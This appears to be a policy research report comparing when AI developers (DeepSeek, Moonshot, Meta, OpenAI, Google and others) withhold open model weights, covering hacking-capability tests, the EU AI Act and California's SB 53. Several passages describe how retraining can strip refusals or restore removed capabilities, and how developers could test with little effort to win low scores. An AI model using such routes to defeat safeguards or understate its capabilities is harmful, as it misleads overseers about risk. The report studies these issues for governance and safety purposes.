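With Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot instead removed material about hacking from the training data and from the practice tasks on which the model improves by trial and error, while trying to preserve its general programming skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes.

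Moonshot's changes lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5% to 81%, so it kept most of its hacking skill. It still scored higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, and anyone who replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro would have gained a better hacking tool.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this threshold is relative, and its strictness depends on which models count as the frontier. If closed models count, Moonshot could publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one, but no better. DeepSeek would put such a model in L3. If Moonshot meant only the open-weight frontier, the aim is much stricter, and K3.1 Pro may have come close to violating it, since even the weaker Kimi K3 had beaten GLM-5.2.

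In either case, Moonshot described an aim rather than a condition for release. It gave no score above which it would have withheld the weights, and it published them on schedule in early November.

观察者网 reports similar announcements from Tencent and Alibaba, which both said they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to limit the risks of publishing weights. Tencent's announcement concerned its Hy4 model, Reuters reported on 4 November 2026. 观察者网 gives no test results for either company, so it is hard to say whether their measures will have more effect than Moonshot's. It also doesn't mention a level of hacking ability at which either would stop publishing weights. Alibaba has not stopped. TechNode reported on 4 December that it had released a new open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

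### Z.ai's delay and MiniMax's silence

Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.ai, describe how the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let selected security partners examine the model in controlled conditions, then opened access more widely and offered the model through its API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

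Staging a release in this way lets defenders use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download it. The model that attackers eventually download is just as capable, though. A short delay helps with flaws that defenders can fix quickly, but many organisations take months to update their software.

The November guidance brings Z.ai closer to the safety framework it promised at Seoul, but is not that framework. It makes recommendations for open-weight developers in general and says that it does not offer definitive answers. It does not commit Z.ai to withhold any particular model or to apply the three zones to its next release. Still, Z.ai, a leading open-weight developer, has endorsed the principle that some weights should stay private, and would find it awkward to reject that principle in negotiations.

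MiniMax does not appear to have announced a release threshold, a staged release or a reduction in its models' hacking ability. It has continued to launch models, and TechNode reported the launch of MiniMax's new flagship, M4, the day after DeepSeek posted its policy.

### Withholding weights or removing a capability

The Chinese developers are thus using two different strategies, with Z.ai's delay as a temporary form of withholding.

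| Developer | Withholding weights | Removing a capability first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Conditions in the December policy, since taken offline | An option when the risk is unacceptable |
| Moonshot | No condition announced | Removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Tencent | No condition reported | Announced measures against cyberattack ability |
| Alibaba | No condition reported | Announced measures against cyberattack ability |
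| Z.ai | Delayed GLM-5.3, then published it | Recommends filtering training data in its joint guidance |
| MiniMax | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

Removal appeals to a company like Moonshot because it can keep publishing its flagship model and gives up only some performance on tasks that few of its customers need.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, when defences have improved or it understands the model better. If it instead removes a dangerous capability and publishes the weights, it cannot recall them if the removal fails. Withholding also protects against dangers that the developer has noticed but does not know how to remove, as long as nobody steals the weights.

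How well removal works depends heavily on when the developer does it. Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which models that had never seen hazardous material resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had patched after training, without losing performance on unrelated tasks. Making a finished model "unlearn" something has been much less successful. Researchers have reversed the effects of some of the best methods by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

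This suggests that Moonshot intervened at the right stage. But filtering has limits too. A user can give the model the missing information, for instance by connecting it to documents, and researchers can't yet reliably tell which training material produces which skill. Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming and careful reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The 81% score fits that explanation, but it could also mean that the filter missed a lot of material.

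Anyone who wanted to restore the lost skill would have to retrain the model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has around three trillion parameters, that would take a lot of computing power and expertise. This would stop most criminals but probably not a government, and any group that succeeded could share the retrained model.

Tse and colleagues also mention a way to combine the two strategies. Researchers have tried to confine selected capabilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer could publish most of a model and withhold only the dangerous part. They have so far demonstrated this only in small models.

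An agreement could accommodate both strategies by limiting what published weights can do. A developer whose model exceeded the limit could either withhold the weights or weaken the model before release. Tests for compliance would have to include a serious attempt to restore the capability through retraining. Otherwise a developer could pass by suppressing a capability that users would soon recover, and a competitor that had withheld its own weights could reasonably consider that unfair.

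Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing enough hacking ability to hinder attackers would probably also make a model less useful for this work, because finding flaws to fix them takes much the same skill as finding flaws to exploit them.

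## When do American and European developers say they will withhold weights?

American developers have published longer safety frameworks than Chinese developers have, but most of their rules apply to any kind of release. Meta and OpenAI go further than the rest, as Meta promises to train a model in dangerous skills before deciding whether to publish its weights, and OpenAI did this with the open-weight models it published in 2025. Mistral does not appear to have published any threshold, so the closest European equivalents are the EU's AI Act and its accompanying voluntary code.

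### Meta's three risk tiers

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. It covered cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model it rated "critical", and not to release one it rated "high" until it had reduced the risk. Meta described the framework as a first iteration, and announced a stricter version in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

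That version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third risk area. For each area, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one scenario, a small group with low or moderate skills learns to carry out the complex laboratory work needed for a known biological weapon. A model's tier depends on how much it would help.

| Tier | What Meta finds before adding safeguards | What Meta may then do |
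|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development could itself contribute substantially, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk | Deploy it on the same condition as for high, and continue development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels |

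By October 2026 Meta had moved to a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When it released Muse Spark Open that month, Meta wrote that the model met the framework's release thresholds, but the announcement did not list them. The April version shows how the tiers worked, though Meta may since have changed the details.

Meta rates a model for a particular kind of deployment, so the same model could be rated moderate when offered through an API and high when published as weights. Its testers consider attackers who try to trick the model with prompts and, if the weights will be open, also those who continue training it. Meta therefore promises to train any model it might publish on the dangerous skills, to estimate the most an attacker could get it to do.

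Meta tests a model's hacking ability in two stages. It first gives the model simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it in that form until it has finished harder tests. Otherwise, Meta rates it moderate or lower. The model keeps its high rating if, for example, it completes an attack on a realistic corporate network without setting off the standard alarms, or writes working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

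The first stage is stricter than the figure of 75% suggests. Suppose a model has a 13% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of solving a given challenge at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

A model that succeeds in only one of eight attempts could trigger the harder tests. This sensitivity is useful for open weights because an attacker can rerun a downloaded model as often as their hardware allows.

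Meta's thresholds mostly do not depend on what rivals have released. Meta includes an outcome only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and no general-purpose AI, and its hacking scenarios make a similar comparison with a world without frontier AI. Meta does test comparable models and report their results for context, and the word "uniquely" in the critical tier could allow a comparison with them. But under the April text, a model rated high would not drop to moderate just because DeepSeek had published a similar one.

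Meta's safeguards for biology are harder to apply to open weights. Its example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under adversarial attack. Those rates might be adequate for an API with filters and monitoring, but they would be a poor measure of the risk of publishing weights, because users can retrain them. To decide whether to release weights, Meta would have to rely on its broader promise to consider such users.

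Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, oversees the whole process and approves deployments, with support from a Director of Alignment and Risk. The board has general oversight of compliance. Wang also presents Meta's new models to the public, so this arrangement has the same weakness as DeepSeek's committee. But Meta promises to publish a report on each frontier release, with its test results and its reasons, and to update the report if a closed model later becomes open.

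### Which models Meta has opened

Meta launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023, but it kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, according to Fortune (2026). In October it released Muse Spark Open, which is the same model as Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026).

By then Meta had two stronger models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder through its API. Meta did not say at launch whether it would publish that model's weights either (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*), and it has since withheld them.

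Meta published version 1.2 six weeks after releasing its successor. A company could follow such a schedule for purely commercial reasons, because the schedule lets it give away a product only once it has a better one to sell. Unless the company reports which tier the withheld model reached, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it withheld the model for safety or business reasons.

In July, Meta (2026) rated the risk from an earlier version, Muse Spark 1.1, as high before safeguards, though moderate or lower for loss of control. Meta released the model after judging that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. If version 1.2 was at least as capable, its risk before safeguards was probably high too. Any safeguards that ran on Meta's servers would not have applied to the downloadable copy.

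Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for that reason and reported strong results in the risk categories it measured. In its announcement, Meta did not say whether the model had been high risk before that training, or whether the safeguards had withstood an attempt to remove them through further training. It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report.

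### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It tested the larger one by simulating a well-equipped attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. The developer tries to make its own model as capable as possible at something harmful, then measures how capable it becomes.

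For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. They also let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it as a programming agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release these altered models.

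According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" capability level in either area, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, defined a level called High. In biology, a model reached High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Because that baseline was fixed, the threshold did not shift as newer tools appeared. In hacking, a model reached High if it could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important software flaws by itself.

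| Comparison | Result for the maliciously trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level | Below it in both biology and hacking |
| OpenAI o3, a closed model itself below High | Weaker than o3 |
| Other open-weight models | Possibly a marginal increase in biological capability, but no substantial advance |

On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High capability level. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

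This was the kind of retraining test that Tse and colleagues later recommended, and OpenAI ran it with training tools that few attackers have. But it covered only two areas, and later researchers may find better training methods or connect the model to better software. A margin below the threshold gives some protection against such improvements. The comparison with o3 suggests there was a margin but doesn't show how large it was.

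OpenAI's answers to the two questions supported the same decision in August 2025, so it did not have to say which question mattered more. The answers would conflict if a future model reached High capability when several Chinese open-weight models had already reached it.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its own requirements if another developer released a High model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to conclude that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Taken literally, the last condition would be hard for an open release to meet, since users can strip the safeguards from published weights. So the High threshold probably worked as a limit on OpenAI's open models, although the framework did not state it as one.

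OpenAI made a smaller open release in October 2025, called gpt-oss-safeguard. It retrained the gpt-oss models to sort content according to a policy the user writes. The release raised few new questions about dangerous capability because OpenAI had already published gpt-oss. OpenAI's closed models are now far more capable than gpt-oss, so the 2025 tests don't show whether it would publish a model near today's frontier.

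### Google, Nvidia and Amazon

Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon, all part of METR's comparison, do not appear to set a lower or separate capability level for publishing weights.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.0, from September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a misuse level, Google prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, before making the model generally available. An internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough.

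The framework also calls for stronger protection against theft of the weights as a model's capabilities rise. It would make little sense for a company to publish weights that it thinks it must protect from theft, so these security levels amount to an unstated release threshold. Google could state that threshold in one sentence. In an earlier version of the framework, Google warned that one company's security measures would do much less good if others did not adopt similar ones.

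When Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that the model's improved performance in science had led it to test whether the model could help people make harmful substances, and that it had found the risk to be low. Gemma models have been much smaller than Google's closed Gemini flagships, which keeps them away from the critical levels without Google having to refuse a release.

Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* rates a model by its capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and applies closer scrutiny as the rating rises. The dangers it covers include cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Intended use is a weak guide for an open-weight model, because people who download it can use it however they like. Nvidia has had little reason to confront this problem, since Nemotron 3 Ultra was far behind the leading open models on Amazon's programming test.

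The question is more immediate for Amazon, which has just published the strongest American open-weight model. Its framework sets critical thresholds for weapons, offensive hacking and automated AI research, and Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses one without appropriate safeguards. As with Google, whether this promise would prevent the release of weights depends on whether the company counts safeguards that a downloader could remove.

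### What the AI Act requires of open models

The EU's AI Act does not forbid anyone to publish weights, but it places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers can contest that presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model trained with less computation if it considers the model just as capable.

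A common rule of thumb shows roughly where that line falls. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time. The number of tokens that would take such a model to the line is therefore:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion) ≈ 40 trillion

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so a model of this size could approach the threshold with a fairly ordinary amount of data, and reinforcement learning adds more operations. A fixed threshold is easier to apply than DeepSeek's tiers. But it measures training computation rather than danger, so a small model with specialised training could be good at hacking and still fall below it.

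The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the Act exempts providers of open-source models from keeping the standard documentation on training and design, unless the models pose systemic risk. Constantin pointed out this exception when Meta was deciding about Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark Open might not qualify for the exemption in any case, because its licence restricts some commercial use and the exemption covers only free and open-source licences.

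The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says providers have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that signatories that follow the code are complying with the Act.

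The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk and asks for more scrutiny where the risk is greater. Its signatories must always consider four risks, listed in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

These are almost exactly the four areas in DeepSeek's policy, which also shares the code's terms "systemic risk" and "safety margin". DeepSeek may have drawn on the code directly, or both documents may reflect ideas already common in the field.

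For each risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. The signatory also writes acceptance criteria for when it would consider the risk tolerable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards that might fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take further measures, which can include restricting the model or not putting it on the market.

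Signatories' safeguards must withstand attacks such as harmful retraining, and signatories must take into account how they release a model. These requirements come close to a rule on open weights, because a company that relied on filters on its own servers would find it hard to justify the same risk rating for a downloadable copy of its model.

Each signatory still chooses its own tiers and criteria, so Google and Mistral could both follow the code and withhold weights at very different levels of risk. The Commission can compare their choices because signatories submit their frameworks and model reports to its AI Office. No comparable body sees both Chinese and American developers' internal assessments.

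The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption is reasonable for preventing theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. It also means that a release by a company that hasn't signed the code can reduce the signatories' duties.

### Who signed, and how far the rules reach

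Four of the twelve leading open-weight developers (Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Mistral) are on the European Commission's list of signatories. Meta, Nvidia and the six Chinese companies are not. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Mistral is the only one of the twelve based in Europe. By signing the code, it agreed to write a framework with tiers and acceptance criteria for any of its models that pose systemic risk, and to send the framework to the Commission. The code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so Mistral may have given the Commission a release threshold that its competitors cannot see. METR found Mistral without a framework in December 2025, and the company does not appear to have published one since.

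The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The leading open-weight models were all released after the duties took effect, so they don't get the extension to August 2027 that older models have.

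As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal case against an open-weight developer. This is weak evidence that it will be lenient, because four months is a short time for a new regulator. Without a fine or a case, nobody yet knows what level of risk the Commission would consider too high for publishing weights.

A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act, which applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes the same point about the code. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. If a Kimi or DeepSeek model passes the computing threshold, its developer should notify the Commission, assess the risks and appoint a representative in the EU, as an American company would.

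A Chinese developer could try to avoid this by excluding European users in its licence. In 2025, Meta similarly withheld the licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the Commission's guidance, a European business that built a model with such an exclusion into its own product could become responsible for it as the provider.

Enforcement would still be difficult. The Commission could pressure a company that sells API access or cloud services to European customers, as Alibaba does, but it would have less influence over a developer with no European business. An order to withdraw a model also wouldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. The Act is therefore most useful before publication, when the risk of losing European business could still persuade a developer to withhold the weights.

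### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on large developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it and review it at least once a year.

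Companies choose their own thresholds under this law too. Brookings, an American think tank, says it relies on disclosure rather than limits on what models may do. But once a covered company publishes a threshold, the law requires the company to follow it. If Meta's published framework prohibits a release and Meta goes ahead, California can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

A company can avoid a penalty by changing its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A $1 million penalty alone would not deter a company the size of Meta, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

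The law defines deploying a model to include letting others modify or copy it, so releasing open weights counts as deployment. The Seoul commitments left that question open. Under the law, every developer of a covered model, large or small, must publish a transparency report before deploying it.

Many open-weight models may still be too small for the law to cover. By the same rule of thumb, a model with Muse Spark Open's 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. Later training also counts towards the total, but 400 trillion is still far more than the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3. SB 53 could therefore apply to Meta's Muse Wonder but not to the smaller models whose weights Meta publishes.

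### The developers' thresholds compared

The entries for Meta and OpenAI describe the April 2026 and April 2025 frameworks, since both companies have revised their safety rules since then.

| Developer | Risk areas | Type of threshold | Rule for open weights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Mostly absolute | Same tiers, but Meta must test the model after training it in dangerous skills | Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk |
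| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Absolute, with an exception if a rival releases a High model | No general rule; for gpt-oss, malicious fine-tuning and a comparison with other open models | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of human control | Absolute | No separate level found; security levels imply a limit | Internal governance body |
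| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, discrimination | Rating by capability, use and autonomy | No separate level found | Internal reviewers |
| Mistral | The code's four risks, for models with systemic risk | Not public | Safeguards must take account of the release method, under the code | Mistral, under the Commission's supervision |

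## Could such different thresholds be made into one?

DeepSeek and the EU's Code of Practice cover the same four risk areas, except that the code adds radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. The other policies overlap less. Meta and OpenAI have no threshold for manipulation, and Tse and colleagues see no special reason to withhold weights over loss of control. But all the published policies cover cyberattacks, which Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba also had in mind when they set out to weaken their models.

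Chemical and biological weapons appear in all the policies too, but hacking is easier to test. A tester can build a dummy network and see whether an attack on it works, whereas nobody can safely let someone finish making a pathogen with a model's help. If the developers could agree on only one threshold, one for hacking would be the natural start.

### One model under four policies

Even on hacking, the policies differ in how much danger they tolerate and what they compare it with. One case to apply them to is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested jointly in July. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. In ExploitBench, a model has to write attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% but never ran code of its own choosing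 on the target, which the leading American models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

| Policy | What it asks about hacking | Where Kimi K3 would probably fall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | How does the model compare with the best open-weight and closed models? | L2: it beat GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, but not the leading closed models |
| Meta, April 2026 | Can it attack a realistic corporate network without setting off alarms, or exploit a critical flaw in popular software? | Unclear: it completed one network, but that network did not penalise alarms |
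| OpenAI, April 2025 | Can it automate operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important flaws by itself? | Probably below High: the network was weakly defended, and ExploitBench supplies the flaws |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Would the weights extend the frontier of hacking ability? | Acceptable if closed models count, but not if only open-weight models do |

The developers disagree partly because they use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, Meta's with a hypothetical world without general-purpose AI, and DeepSeek's with the latest models. These baselines move further apart every year. DeepSeek will always rate a model L1 if it is slightly weaker than its best open-weight rival, even though each new generation of such models has a larger advantage over the tools of 2021.

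Each company also leaves the decision to its own people. Who decides matters most when the policy relies on judgement, as DeepSeek's does. If two companies had to use the same cutoff score on the same test, it would matter much less that one leaves the decision to a committee and the other to its Chief AI Officer.

### Three releases and one red line

A hypothetical danger scale from 0 to 100 shows what happens when developers use different kinds of threshold. The red line is at 75, the best open-weight model scores 60, and the best closed model scores 80. Developers A, B and C then finish models that score 65, 71 and 77, and each wants to publish its weights.

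Suppose the purely relative rule allows a developer to publish any model scoring no more than 10 points above the best open-weight model, and the absolute rule allows any model scoring below 75. DeepSeek's rule sorts models into tiers and requires a red-line analysis for those in L2 and L3.

| Model | Rise over the best open-weight model | Relative rule | Absolute rule | DeepSeek's mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
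| A, 65 | 5 | Publish | Publish | L2, 10 points below the red line: may publish |
| B, 71 | 6 | Publish | Publish | L2, 4 points below the red line: may publish |
| C, 77 | 6 | Publish | Withhold | L2, 2 points above the red line: withhold |

Under the relative rule, the limit starts at 70, rises to 75 when A publishes and to 81 when B does. C can then publish its model, which scores 77. Its marginal risk is small because it adds only 6 points to what people can already download, but it is past the red line. If C had finished first, before A and B raised the limit, the same rule would have stopped it, because 77 is 17 points above the 60 available at the start.

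DeepSeek's mixed rule stops C because a model between the best open-weight model and the best closed model still needs a red-line analysis. That makes it considerably better than a purely relative rule. But it fails if an outsider publishes a model at 77, because a DeepSeek model at 76 would then be L1 and would not need the analysis.

The mixed rule also depends on an accurate test. Suppose test scores vary around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. C's model, whose true score is 77, would then score below 75 about 25% of the time. If the developers withheld every model that scored 70 or more, the chance of clearing C's model by mistake would fall to about 1%. But B would then have to withhold its model 63% of the time instead of 9%, even though the model's true score of 71 is below the red line. DeepSeek requires a documented margin of this kind only for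 L3, so it would not require one for C's model, which is L2.

Relative thresholds also loosen when closed models improve. If the best closed model's score rises from 80 to 90, an open-weight model at 82 drops from L3 to L2 and no longer needs the documented margin. If a rule required developers to stay 10 points behind the best closed model, the same improvement would raise the limit from 70 to 80, past the red line, even if nobody had published new weights.

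It is debatable whether a closed model should count as something attackers already have, since service-level safeguards may keep them from using the full capability its score measures. The choice of reference models also makes a large difference. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, so including Mythos Preview among the frontier models would raise the L3 boundary on that test by more than 16 points.

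### The case for comparing a model with its rivals

The main argument for relative thresholds is that withholding a model protects no one if people can already download a similar one. The developer loses users, and attackers use a rival's model instead. Defenders also lose the use of the withheld model. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, DeepSeek's policy weighs the risk of misuse against the benefit to security teams that run a model on their own machines and to people who build safety tools from it.

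A relative threshold is also easier for developers to accept. No company has to withhold a model while a competitor distributes an equivalent one, and the parties don't have to agree on how dangerous a given skill is. They only have to agree on which model is better, which is easier than deciding how much help to a would-be attacker is too much.

This argument is sound for a single release by a company that can't influence the others, but it is weaker as a rule for a group. Each of A, B and C could truthfully say that its own release changed little, yet together they raised the level from 60 to 77. The purpose of an agreement is to let the companies influence each other's releases.

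The argument also assumes that the two models are alike in everything that matters to an attacker, but their scores don't reflect what they cost to run. AISI compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. A new open-weight model that scores no higher than an existing one can still add a good deal of risk if it is much cheaper to run.

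The parties could still set the limit by comparison, but with a fixed baseline. They might agree never to publish a model that scores more than 10 points above the best open-weight model on the day they signed. In the example, the limit would stay at 70, so A could publish but B and C could not. This would in effect be an absolute threshold, but the parties wouldn't first have to agree on where the red line lies. DeepSeek's evaluators already have to record cumulative risk, but the company hasn't said what level would be unacceptable.

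Another possibility is to measure the gap between closed and open-weight models in time. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone has the same capability. Developers could promise to wait, say, nine months after a closed model reaches a given capability level before publishing the weights of a model at that level. That would guarantee defenders some time but would not limit how capable open-weight models could eventually become. It therefore suits hacking, where people can repair software, better than biological weapons.

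An absolute threshold is hardest to maintain when an outsider exceeds it. If a company that never signed publishes a model at 77, signatories achieve little by withholding one at 76, and they will be under pressure to publish it. An agreement could let them publish up to the outsider's level once they have jointly confirmed the outsider's result. This exception should not apply when the outsider is a signatory's subsidiary or partner, because signatories could then arrange a breach in order to publish their own models.

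A reasonable combination would use comparisons with other models to decide which models need the most testing, and a fixed level to decide whether their weights may be released. DeepSeek's policy is already close to this. The policy would need to add a safety margin at L2 and require a red-line analysis for any model above some fixed score, even if a better model is already available.

### Why two testers get different scores

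A common threshold is useful only if different testers would agree on whether a model has crossed it. The American evaluations of Chinese models suggest that testers would often disagree.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. DeepSeek's own figures showed the model performing about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were not public. V4 Pro was only 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 16 points behind on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

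A developer can make its model look more capable by choosing favorable tests, without faking any results. A release threshold would reverse this incentive for dangerous skills, because a developer that wants to publish the weights would prefer a low score. The easiest way to get one is to test with little effort, which is hard for outsiders to detect.

CAISI combines results from many tests by giving each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. With its scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the chance that a model solves a task is:

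1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4 Pro's ability was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula implies a 76% chance of success for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. Such a scale is an attractive basis for a shared threshold because testers can use different tasks and still compare models on it, provided that some of the tasks or models overlap.

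The formula assumes that all the tasks measure a single ability, which is only roughly true. Mythos Preview scored more than 16 points higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but 5 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles. A model that is exceptional at one dangerous skill could therefore get an unremarkable overall score. CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking when it assessed GLM-5.2, and a threshold might have to cover an even narrower set of skills.

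A model does better with more attempts, more computation and better supporting software. CAISI allowed about a million tokens for each hacking puzzle, counting each input token as a fraction of a token. AISI allowed 2.5 million for each of five attempts at its short tasks, and up to 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. The wording of the instructions can also matter. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

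GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later. The difference is small, but a limit of 23% would have allowed the release of the model's weights based on the first score and blocked it based on the second.

Small numbers of attempts add more doubt. Kimi K3's single success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can run the model ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success:

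1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A promise never to publish a model that "can" complete The Last Ones would therefore be too vague. Developers would have to specify how often the model must succeed, in how many attempts and with how many tokens.

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss in 2025 was a more demanding test of how users could change a model after release than CAISI's or AISI's tests. CAISI switched off the American models' server-side filters to measure their capabilities, but left the trained-in refusals of all the models in place, including GLM-5.2's. It calls its results on refusals a lower bound because users can strip those refusals out. AISI did not try to optimise the open-weight models it tested either.

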